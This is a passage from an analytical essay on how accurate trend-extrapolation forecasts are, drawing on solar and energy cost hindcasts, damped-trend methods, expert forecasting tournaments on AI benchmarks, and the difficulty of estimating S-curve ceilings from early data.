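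Dardour and colleagues report that overcapacity pushed Chinese manufacturers to sell modules close to or even below cost, so part of the recent fall in prices reflects a glut rather than lower costs and could reverse. But all of these prices are below the median forecast, which is about $0.34 in 2025 dollars. A forecaster who had assumed no change from 2013 would have been 12 times too high on the ITRPV figure. Extrapolation did much better than that, but its forecast of "about $0.25" would have been a poor basis for planning a factory.

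For solar electricity, as opposed to modules, extrapolation seems to have been slightly too optimistic. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected power from household systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030, and power from large plants to cost about two thirds as much. Interpolating gives about 2.3 cents for a large plant in 2025. Dardour and colleagues report a global average of 4.4 cents, or roughly 3 cents without the inflation since 2010. The comparison is rough because the forecast and the outcome cover different sets of projects. Solar plants also require land, labour, wiring and loans, whose costs need not follow the price of the panel.

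### Models that expected a slowdown

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine modelling teams, using the kind of large energy-economy models that inform climate policy. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which compounds to 80% over a decade, compared with 23% at the average projected rate.

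The modellers call these outputs projections, because they follow from a scenario and are not meant as forecasts. That may excuse an error in any single number, but it hardly explains why nearly three thousand numbers were all wrong in the same direction. Way and colleagues mostly blame limits that modellers had built in, such as a floor below which solar costs could never fall. Actual costs fell below several of these floors. Way and colleagues also found that past projections by the International Energy Agency overestimated costs, and the agency underestimated solar deployment as well. In 2010, Farmer and Arjun Makhijani forecast 2020 solar costs by simply applying Wright's law, and their forecast came far closer than any of the model projections.

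Way and colleagues ran their own hindcasts using a version of Wright's law with error bands. Most later costs for solar power, wind power and batteries fell inside the 95% intervals. The method did less well for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, whose record was short and volatile. Like the earlier hindcasts, these were also given the actual figures for later deployment, so they tested the link between production and cost, not a complete forecast.

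Extrapolation can also underestimate how fast costs will fall. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which experts and models based on Moore's and Wright's laws tended to predict slower declines than occurred. Farmer and Lafond's long-range forecasts erred in the opposite direction, so no simple correction would work for every trend.

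The cost of solar power has fallen more slowly since 2020. Dardour and colleagues put the average cost of building a large solar plant at $5,399 per kilowatt in 2010, $1,069 in 2020 and $667 in 2025, all in 2025 dollars. That is a fall of 15% a year in the 2010s and 9% a year since. The cost of the electricity rose slightly in 2025, from $43 to $44 per megawatt-hour, according to PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh*, even though IRENA reports that the world added more than 500 gigawatts of solar capacity that year. Dardour and colleagues attribute the stall to more expensive financing in China. New plants also ran at a slightly lower share of their capacity than the year before. Dardour and colleagues expect costs to keep falling until 2035, but more slowly than in the past.

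One flat year is weak evidence of a change in trend, since a random walk with solar's usual noise would produce many of them. The slowdown in the decline of building costs since 2020 is more substantial. A forecast made in 2020 from only the previous decade's data would have put the 2025 cost at about $475, 29% below the actual figure. Storage shows no such slowdown. The cost of installing large batteries fell by almost 30% in 2025 and was about 95% lower than in 2010.

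### What the sample leaves out

These technologies are not a random sample. Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find with at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, and Farmer and Lafond also selected mainly by availability. Researchers are more likely to document successful technologies than ones that disappeared. Lafond and colleagues say their data probably have "a strong sample bias" because the series come from published studies of experience curves.

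Farmer and Lafond's sample is also narrow, since 39 of its 53 technologies are industrial chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book and end at about that date. The hindcast therefore largely measures how predictable costs were in the post-war chemical industry. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time with a random half of the technologies removed, and the growth of the errors hardly changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual series, but it can't correct for bias in the whole sample, because a random half of a biased sample has the same bias.

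The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped are a bigger problem, because they tested for improvement using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster partway through that record would not have had. The test could therefore exclude a technology that got cheaper for ten years and then stalled for twenty, which is the kind of case in which extrapolation fails. Such a reversal happened with coal power plants, whose construction costs fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980.

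Most of the dropped series, which include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and gas pipelines, had flat or noisy costs, though, so they don't seem to be exponential trends that broke. Extrapolating them would have predicted little change, which would often have been about right. The filter also suits the question to some extent, since the premise concerns curves that are already exponential. A better design would select technologies using only their early years and then forecast the rest. Until someone does that, it is reasonable to treat the published errors as somewhat too small.

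Nuclear power is among the 13, and critics of technological optimism often cite it. Its costs in the United States rose by a factor of two or three over the period that Farmer and Lafond plot. This is strong evidence against assuming that any new technology will get cheaper, but weak evidence against extrapolation, because the cost trend was itself upward. Expert forecasts did worse than extrapolation, underestimating American nuclear costs by a factor of about three for several decades. Way and colleagues say that inflation-adjusted costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, including fossil fuels, whose prices are close to what they were 140 years ago, and carbon capture. So the record supports extrapolating an exponential decline that is already established, but gives no reason to expect one in a technology that has yet to show it.

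Most of the declines are also slow. Only five of the 53 technologies got cheaper by more than about 12% a year: transistors, computer memory, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. The evidence on fast exponentials therefore comes from just these five cases, four of them in electronics. DNA sequencing was the fastest, halving in cost about every ten months over 13 years of data. METR's original doubling time for AI time horizons, seven months, is shorter than any halving time in the sample. The error formula might still hold at that speed, but nobody has tested it there, and technologies that improved faster have also tended to have larger shocks.

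A final difficulty is that these studies measure cost rather than capability. They all track the price of something fairly fixed, such as a watt of solar capacity or a tonne of ammonia, whereas a test score or a time horizon has no such fixed unit of output. Farmer and Lafond used only unit costs because those are comparable across technologies, but even their data don't hold quality constant, since a television set from the end of their series is a much better product than one from the beginning.

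Some of the evidence on costs also applies to AI capabilities. The hindcasts bear directly on the price of computing, and cheaper computing helps make AI systems more capable. Performance measures have sometimes been predictable too. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a study that fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014, and the counts for the next four years fell within its prediction intervals. But that was a four-year forecast based on 44 years of data for a single famous technology. No test of capability-score forecasts is comparable to the 6,391 cost forecasts across 53 technologies, so a forecaster who extrapolates those scores is relying on an analogy with costs.

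## How other default forecasts compare

Hindcasts measure how far off extrapolated trends tend to be. But a forecaster who doesn't extrapolate still has to produce a number some other way, so choosing a default also requires knowing whether another method would have been more accurate.

The simplest alternative is to forecast no change, using the latest value for every future year. A constant-increment forecast adds last year's gain every year, which gives a straight line on an ordinary axis. A damped trend starts from the recent growth rate and lets it fade. Expert judgement uses no formula. Forecasters ask people who know the field and usually take the median of their answers.

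### How damping works

Suppose a quantity stands at $y_0$ and has been growing at a rate $g$ per year. A damped trend multiplies the growth rate by a factor $\phi$, between 0 and 1, in each successive year. The forecast for $h$ years ahead is then

$$\hat{y}_h = y_0 (1 + g\phi)(1 + g\phi^2)\cdots(1 + g\phi^h).$$

Setting $\phi$ to 1 gives the plain exponential, and setting it to 0 gives no change. If growth has been 40% a year and $\phi$ is 0.9, the quantity grows by 36% in the first year, 32.4% in the second and 23.6% in the fifth. After five years it is 3.6 times its starting value. If growth stayed at 40%, it would be 5.4 times, which is 48% higher than with $\phi$ at 0.9.

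The table shows the forecasts for a quantity that grew by 40% last year and now stands at 100.

| Default | 1 year ahead | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Constant increments | 129 | 157 | 243 | 386 |
| Damped trend, $\phi = 0.9$ | 136 | 180 | 363 | 809 |
| Exponential | 140 | 196 | 538 | 2,893 |

Damping makes the forecast level off eventually, here at about 2,700, but this ceiling isn't based on anything about the technology. The forecast is also sensitive to $\phi$. Lowering $\phi$ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the five-year forecast from 363 to 263.

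For a falling quantity, a forecast that assumes constant increments predicts a larger decline than an exponential forecast does. If a price fell from $100 to $90 in the past year and kept falling by $10 a year, it would reach zero in nine more years.

### The Makridakis competitions

Most of the evidence on damping comes from competitions that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. In the first competition, he and his colleagues withheld the end of each of 1,001 time series and tested how well 21 automatic methods forecast it. Every method was much less accurate beyond the first few periods, and those that extended a straight line typically overshot.

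Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested whether damping would help on the same series. They started from Holt's method, a standard technique that keeps running estimates of a series' level and its gain per period. They then added the factor $\phi$, choosing for each series the value that had best predicted the next observation in the past.

| Periods ahead | Mean error, straight line | Mean error, damped | Median error, straight line | Median error, damped |
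|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 17.9% | 9.1% | 9.3% |
| 12 | 19.9% | 16.7% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| 18 | 24.8% | 21.7% | 13.0% | 11.9% |

For forecasts six periods ahead, damping reduced the mean error but not the median, so the benefit must have come from avoiding some very large errors.

A commercial system called FORSYS damped the trend in every series, more heavily where the data were noisy. It generally had the lowest median errors in the competition, but its mean error was poor because, as Gardner and McKenzie explain, its forecasts fell well below any series that had a strong trend.

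Damping still became the benchmark for other methods. Gardner's later review, *Exponential smoothing*, concludes that forecasters can hardly do better than to apply a damped trend to every series. The method adapts to the data, so it doesn't always damp the trend. On the series from the third competition, the best-fitting version was a true damped trend only about 43% of the time. Otherwise it was a special case of the method, ranging from no trend to an undamped one.

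### Business series and technology series

The competitions provide little direct evidence about exponential trends. Gardner and McKenzie's formula produces an exponential trend if $\phi$ exceeds 1, but they called this "probably a dangerous option" for automatic forecasting and kept $\phi$ at or below 1. The undamped forecasts that overshot were therefore straight lines, whose percentage growth falls over time. In the 40% example, constant increments imply growth of 29% in the first year and 13% in the fifth. An exponential trend would have overshot those series by even more.

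*Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* tests a damped exponential on monthly series from the third competition and reports "encouraging results" against the established methods. This mildly supports damping an exponential as well.

But most of these series are very different from the price of solar panels. Gardner and McKenzie's collection is mostly company sales, industry sales and macroeconomic statistics. Only the monthly series, 617 of the 1,001, have forecasts more than eight periods ahead, so "18 periods" means a year and a half. In a subset of 111 series, their method damped the trend in more than 70% of the quarterly and monthly series but only about 20% of the yearly ones, most of which had a strong trend. Damping made almost no difference to accuracy on the yearly series. There were only 20 of them, so this is weak evidence, but they are the closest match to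 technology data.

The random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond applied to costs helps explain the difference. In that model, $\mu$ is the true yearly change in the logarithm of cost, $K$ is the size of a typical yearly shock and $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the estimated rate by some constant $c$ below 1. The forecast rate is then wrong by $(1-c)\mu$ on average, but the variance that comes from misjudging the rate shrinks to $c^2K^2/m$. The sum of squared bias and variance, $(1-c)^2\mu^2 + c^2K^2/m$, is smallest when

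$$c = \frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2 + K^2/m}.$$

For solar modules in 2013, with $\mu = -0.10$, $K = 0.15$ and 33 yearly changes, $c$ is 0.94, so the forecaster should barely discount the trend. With only five yearly changes, $c$ would be 0.69. For a monthly sales series whose typical shock is ten times its average change, $c$ is 0.38 with five years of data. Business forecasters are right to distrust their trends, because many are mostly noise.

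This formula assumes that the underlying rate stays constant. If growth tends to slow over time, damping is justified even when the data are clean. However, Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in cost forecasts up to 11 years ahead.

Damping improves the forecast in some individual cases and worsens it in others. For the cost of building a solar plant in 2025, damping the previous decade's decline with $\phi = 0.9$ would have raised the forecast from about $475 per kilowatt to about $595, closer to the actual $667. For solar modules between 2013 and 2025, the same damping would have raised the forecast from $0.25 per watt to about $0.44, further from the actual price of around $0.07 in the same dollars.

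### Experts and models on energy costs

Experts might forecast better than a formula because they know things that are not in the data. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) tested this for six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of possible future costs and how likely each is. The study scored these forecasts, along with forecasts from Moore's law and Wright's law made as of various past years, against actual costs in 2019.

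Overall, the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were, and the models' ranges contained those costs much more often. For 2030, too, the experts mostly gave narrower ranges than the models, so they seem to have been overconfident as well as inaccurate. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market changes across the energy sector probably explain why both methods underestimated progress. If so, the results for the six technologies are not independent of each other.

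According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), wind power costs fell far faster in the five years after a 2015 survey than the experts in that survey had predicted. A new survey in 2020 produced forecasts for 2050 that were 50% lower than the old ones. Even so, the experts then expected costs to fall by only about 1.5% to 2.2% a year, far more slowly than they had recently fallen.

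### The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade one another. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

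| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score AI reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models produced all four of these outcomes, so they are more like one large surprise than four. The same participants were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air.

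The Forecasting Research Institute also scored two simple algorithms on the resolved questions, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but none that it beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which simple algorithms can predict easily. The result is therefore better evidence against relying on a single expert than for extending fast exponentials.

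The Forecasting Research Institute's later surveys show much the same pattern for AI. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly asks AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, published by the institute, acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so luck may have helped, but the score came about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

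Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. AI seems to have solved one of these problems in September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, who writes about AI and took part in the panel, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters were right, though, that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

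Not every group's forecasts were too low. In an online survey, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI fairly soon, forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that their median forecasts were close on several tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test (88% against 80.9%), and much too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Judging by their written reasons, the Cybench forecasts were low partly because some respondents had not extended the existing trend. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

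A trend line and a panel have both been used to predict when AI will catch up with superforecasters at forecasting. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger compared AI with superforecasters using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (0 is perfect, and always answering 50% gives 0.25). The best model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. AI scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and extending that trend in a straight line gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the panel's median forecast for when AI would beat the superforecasters' score was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

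The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024 and come from different questions. The objection to the benchmark is fair, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a live contest in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems answered the same questions and tied statistically. The straight-line forecast looks good so far. However, matching superforecasters is easier than beating them, so the superforecasters' forecast of 2028 could still be right.

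### Failing to compound, or holding back

Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding, is a popular explanation for forecasts that are too low. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria demonstrated it in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. Continuing the series gives about 22,000. In experiments like this, two thirds of the participants often gave less than a tenth of the correct figure, and explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

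Later researchers found the bias outside the laboratory. In 2009 Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported that American households that underestimated compound interest borrowed more and saved less. Joris Lammers and colleagues found in March 2020 that Americans tended to think of coronavirus cases as growing linearly, although here instructions did improve their estimates.

The bias is real, but these participants were guessing by intuition, and professional forecasters can calculate growth instead. In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year at an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). At METR's original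 rate of doubling every seven months, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 by the end of December. Doubling every four months would give 6.4. The median forecasts therefore look like correct compounding at the older, slower rate. While the survey was still open, METR estimated that a new model had a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

Revenue forecasts went wrong in a similar way. In the survey of 421 people, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI reports that many respondents had assumed revenue would grow by a factor of two to three each year, which is exponential growth. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure, and the rest arose because revenue grew faster than they had assumed, by a factor of about 4.8.

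The bias also doesn't explain why experts expected energy costs to fall more slowly than they did, because someone who mistakes a falling exponential for a straight line will expect too large a fall. A general failure to recognize exponentials should make forecasts of all fast-growing quantities too low, but an analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier tournament had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power.

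Caution fits these errors better. A cautious forecaster expects fast progress to fall back towards a more normal rate and may also expect a stalled technology to start improving, which would make forecasts too low for AI and too high for hydrogen. Todd says he made the mistake of being cautious in his own forecasts. He did not know whether the faster AI progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also made a mistake close to exponential growth bias, because he failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large on a log scale as one from 10% to 20%.

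Caution was reasonable when the faster trend was based on a year of data, and cautious forecasts would have done well if progress had slowed. But their record on AI since 2022 is poor.

### Matching the default to the series

A forecast of no change is best for a quantity without an established trend, such as the price of crude oil. In Farmer and Lafond's model, extrapolation is more accurate only if the yearly trend $|\mu|$ is larger than $K/\sqrt{m}$, where $K$ is the size of a typical yearly shock and $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. With five yearly changes, the trend has to be at least 45% as large as a typical shock, and with twenty, 22%. This threshold is the same for any forecast distance, because the errors from ignoring a real trend and from misjudging it both grow in proportion to distance.

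A forecast of constant increments suits scores that have been rising by similar amounts each year, including scores with a fixed limit if they are still well below it. It is a poor choice for a price that has been falling by a steady percentage.

A damped trend does best at forecasting noisy monthly or quarterly series more than a few periods ahead. It is also sensible when the growth rate comes from only a few years of data, or when the forecast extends more than a decade, because even well-established cost trends have tended to slow over that span. For a yearly series with a long, steady record of percentage growth, the plain exponential is the better default up to about ten years ahead, at least for costs.

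The choice of default matters more for faster trends and longer forecasts. If something grows 10% a year, a two-year forecast of no change is 17% below the exponential forecast. If it doubles every four months, the two forecasts differ by a factor of 64, and even mild damping changes the forecast a lot. When the record doesn't clearly favour one default, a forecaster can average several. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, note that the best entries in the fourth Makridakis competition combined several methods, and that combining helps most when the methods make different errors.

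Experts are most useful when a technology has little past trend to extend. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a new technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, instead of predicting its cost. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar and wind power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

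## The objection that every exponential becomes an S-curve

The most common objection to extrapolating an exponential is that no exponential lasts. Growth eventually reaches a limit, such as the food available to a colony of bacteria or the number of customers for a new product. Wagenvoort (2026) reports in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that solar power supplied about 1.9 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024. If that amount doubled every three years, it would take about 60 years to equal all the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth in a year. The doubling has to stop before then, however much solar panels improve.

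The second, stronger part of the objection is that an S-curve starts out almost exponential, so a long exponential record is poor evidence that the ceiling is far away. This makes premise 3, that nobody knows of anything about to bend the curve, look naive, because we know that something will bend it eventually.

Exponential trends do eventually level off, but this counts against a near-term forecast only if there is some reason to think the trend will level off soon. A trend that levels off in 2080 can still support a forecast for 2028.

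### How closely an S-curve follows its exponential

One way to write the logistic curve is

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_0)}},$$

where $K$ is the ceiling, $r$ is the initial growth rate and $t_0$ is the inflection point. Long before $t_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential $E(t) = Ke^{r(t - t_0)}$. Dividing the logistic curve by this matching exponential gives

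$$\frac{y}{E} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{r(t - t_0)}} = 1 - \frac{y}{K}.$$

A logistic curve is below its matching exponential by the same percentage as it has reached of its ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% below, and at 10% it is 10% below. Its growth rate has also fallen by that percentage.

A shortfall of 10% from the matching exponential is hard to detect. A forecaster has to estimate that exponential from the same data, and an exponential fitted to slightly slowing growth will absorb part of the slowdown. Measurements are also noisy. For world solar capacity, Wagenvoort puts the noise at about 0.5 on a natural-log scale, so readings 40% below the curve or 65% above it are not unusual.

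Jung, Schröder and Timme (2023), in *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars*, fitted exponential and logistic curves to the number of battery electric cars in various countries from 2011 to 2022. The logistic curve's ceiling was unusually easy to choose because it could be the total number of cars on the road. Electric cars had reached only 1.4% of the world's fleet, and in most regions the two curves gave similar growth rates, with the number of electric cars doubling about every 15 months. They estimated that electric cars would reach half of Germany's fleet between 2027 and 2032, depending on which curve they extended.

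Germany will miss the early end of that range by a long way. At the start of 2025, about 3% of its cars were battery electric, roughly half the share that a 15-month doubling time would have produced. The government had abruptly ended its purchase subsidy in December 2023. Growth can therefore slow long before a market nears saturation, and when it does, both the logistic curve and the exponential give wrong forecasts.

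If a logistic ceiling does exist, the damage to an exponential forecast depends on how close it is. Suppose a quantity has reached a fraction $s$ of its ceiling, and a forecaster starts from the latest value and assumes $n$ more doublings at the original pace. The ratio of the forecast to the true value is then

$$1 + s(2^n - 1).$$

The table shows how much too high the forecast is.

| Share of the ceiling already reached | After 1 doubling | After 2 doublings | After 4 doublings |
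|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 15% |
| 5% | 5% | 15% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 150% |
| 25% | 25% | 75% | 375% |
| 50% | 50% | 150% | 750% |

If the ceiling is at least ten times the current level, extrapolating the exponential for two more doublings produces an error of at most 30%, which is tolerable for many purposes. Extrapolating for four doublings is much riskier. This is a reason to measure forecast distance in doublings as well as in years, since two doublings take six years for a quantity that doubles every three years but eight months for one that doubles every four months.

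### Estimating the ceiling early

Fitting an S-curve to the data seldom works as a way to find the ceiling. In 2021 Anders Sandberg and colleagues showed that data from the growth phase contain very little information about the term in the equation that slows growth down. As a result, S-curves often fit past data very well, but their forecasts tend to be poor unless the data already run from before the inflection point to after it.

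Ceilings estimated early also tend to be about twice the latest value. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so such a fit in effect places the inflection point at the present, whenever the fit is made. A forecaster who repeated the fit every year could therefore predict every year that growth was about to slow.

Market researchers often used the Bass model, an S-curve in which some people buy a product on their own initiative and others imitate them. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) similarly reported that the model's estimated ceiling was often close to the number of people who had already adopted the product when the data ended.

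In the review of forecasting by Petropoulos and colleagues, the physicist Theodore Modis warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisier data make this worse. Modis and a colleague, Alain Debecker, ran 35,000 fits on simulated data and tabulated the uncertainty in the ceiling for a given amount of noise and portion of the curve. Modis advises forecasters to try several fits and favour the one with the highest ceiling, if they can justify it. This moves the estimate in the right direction but leaves the size of the correction to the forecaster's judgement.

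Wagenvoort measured the size of the bias by simulating logistic curves with a known ceiling, 50 yearly readings, an initial growth rate of 0.3 a year and noise of about 10%. Wagenvoort cut the data off at various stages, fitted a logistic curve to what was left and compared the estimated ceiling with the true one, repeating this 10,000 times for each stage. The table gives the results for data that stop at 5% of the ceiling.

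| Fitting method | Median estimate, as a multiple of the true ceiling | Middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares on the log-odds scale | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.55 |
| Least squares on the raw values | 0.7 | 0.2 to 20 |

The log-odds method suits the kind of noise in the simulation, but its typical estimate was 60% too low, and even a fairly high estimate was well below the true value. The other method's median estimate was more accurate, but a quarter of its estimates were more than 20 times too high. Estimates still tended to be somewhat too low until the data covered 30% to 40% of the way to the ceiling. Results were similar with other kinds of noise and another type of S-curve.

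Wagenvoort argues that a low ceiling and a high one fit early data almost equally well. This explains why the estimates vary so widely, but not by itself why most of them are too low. The evidence that they tend to be too low comes from the simulations and the similar experience of Modis and the market researchers. The size of the bias varies a good deal. When 5% of the curve is visible, an estimate of 0.4 times the true ceiling is still eight times the current level, whereas Sandberg and colleagues' early estimates cluster around twice the current level.

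Even a badly wrong ceiling causes little error in an S-curve forecast at first. In the simulation, the typical forecast stayed close to the true curve for about five years, by which time the quantity had reached 20% of its ceiling. An exponential at the original growth rate would have been 19% too high by then. After ten years, the exponential would be 95% too high, while a logistic curve with the right growth rate but a ceiling of 0.4 times the true one would be 42% too low. These errors are similar in size (factors of 1.95 and 1.73) but opposite in direction, so replacing an exponential with a fitted S-curve at this stage mostly exchanges one error for another.

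### Correcting the bias

Because the bias is fairly regular, Wagenvoort tried to remove it. The method first fits a logistic curve to the real data. It then uses the estimated growth rate and noise, which are usually about right, to simulate many curves with known ceilings. Fitting these curves at various stages shows how far the estimated ceiling falls short at each stage. The forecaster then finds the stage that best matches the real data and scales up the original estimate accordingly. If the simulated estimates at that stage average 0.4 times the true ceiling, for example, the forecaster divides the real estimate by 0.4.

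The method worked well in simulations. At 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was about right, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value. But the forecaster has to know what kind of noise the data contain, and the method performs worse when the noise is 20% instead of 10%. The noise in the real series is far greater, at about 0.5 for solar capacity and 0.4 for the share of electric cars in new sales, and the electric car series has only 15 readings.

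Wagenvoort therefore presents the resulting forecasts as illustrations. In one, solar capacity rises from 1,852 gigawatts in 2024 to about 9,000 in 2030, or 30% a year. The world added about 500 gigawatts in 2025, which is growth of about 27%, so the forecast was reasonably close in its first year, though slightly too high. One year of data can't show whether the correction made the forecast more accurate, since an ordinary exponential would also have predicted rapid growth.

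### What 120 adoption histories show

If a young technology's own data can't reveal its ceiling, older technologies might help. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, assembled the adoption histories of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Farmer, who co-wrote the main studies of technology costs, is another of the authors. After they rescaled each history to have the same ceiling, initial growth rate and inflection point, the curves looked remarkably alike. In the thesis version of this work, one formula accounts for 93% of the variation:

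$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ry\left[1 - \left(\frac{y}{K}\right)^{\beta}\right].$$

Setting $\beta$ to 1 gives the logistic curve, but a $\beta$ of about 2/3 fits the histories better. This makes the S-curve asymmetric, so growth starts to slow earlier and the final approach to the ceiling takes longer. At a tenth of the ceiling, the asymmetric curve's growth rate has fallen by 22%, compared with 10% for the logistic curve, and the asymmetric curve is 30% below its matching exponential.

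The asymmetry helps a forecaster because the bend should become visible sooner, but an exponential forecast also goes wrong sooner. With this asymmetry, a forecast of two more doublings from a tenth of the ceiling would be 53% too high, compared with 30% under the logistic formula.

It is less clear that adoption ever starts out truly exponential. The Gompertz curve, a popular alternative, has a growth rate that declines from the beginning, and it describes the pooled data quite well. But Wagenvoort shows by simulation that averaging over technologies with different growth rates can produce this pattern even when each began exponentially. Wagenvoort also fitted three types of S-curve to the data above 5% of the ceiling and checked whether they described the earlier years. All three misfitted the earliest growth, the Gompertz curve most systematically. Early growth in these histories seems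 roughly exponential, but it doesn't follow an exact law.

The database can't show that every technology follows an S-curve, because Wagenvoort included only series that covered a complete S-curve and removed any later decline. It therefore leaves out technologies that failed early and those still growing exponentially. In *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, Tankwa (2026) sensibly recommends treating S-curves as empirical regularities rather than causal mechanisms or universal laws.

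Tankwa also warns against mixing up measures of adoption, and the objection's prediction depends on which measure is used. If total solar capacity follows an S-curve, the amount added each year rises, peaks at the inflection point and then falls. If the yearly additions themselves follow an S-curve, they level off and total capacity keeps growing. Someone who says that solar power "must flatten" has to specify which of the two they mean. The objection is weaker still for costs, which have no built-in stopping point.

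The database does help with forecasting, within its limits. Wagenvoort and colleagues start with the range of growth rates and noise levels seen across technologies, then update it with data for the technology in question. In backtests, their forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead with the technology at only 5% of its ceiling. A real forecaster would not know the technology was at 5%, but the method doesn't use that information. It does use a value of $\beta$ estimated from the same 120 histories, so the test is slightly easier than a real forecast.

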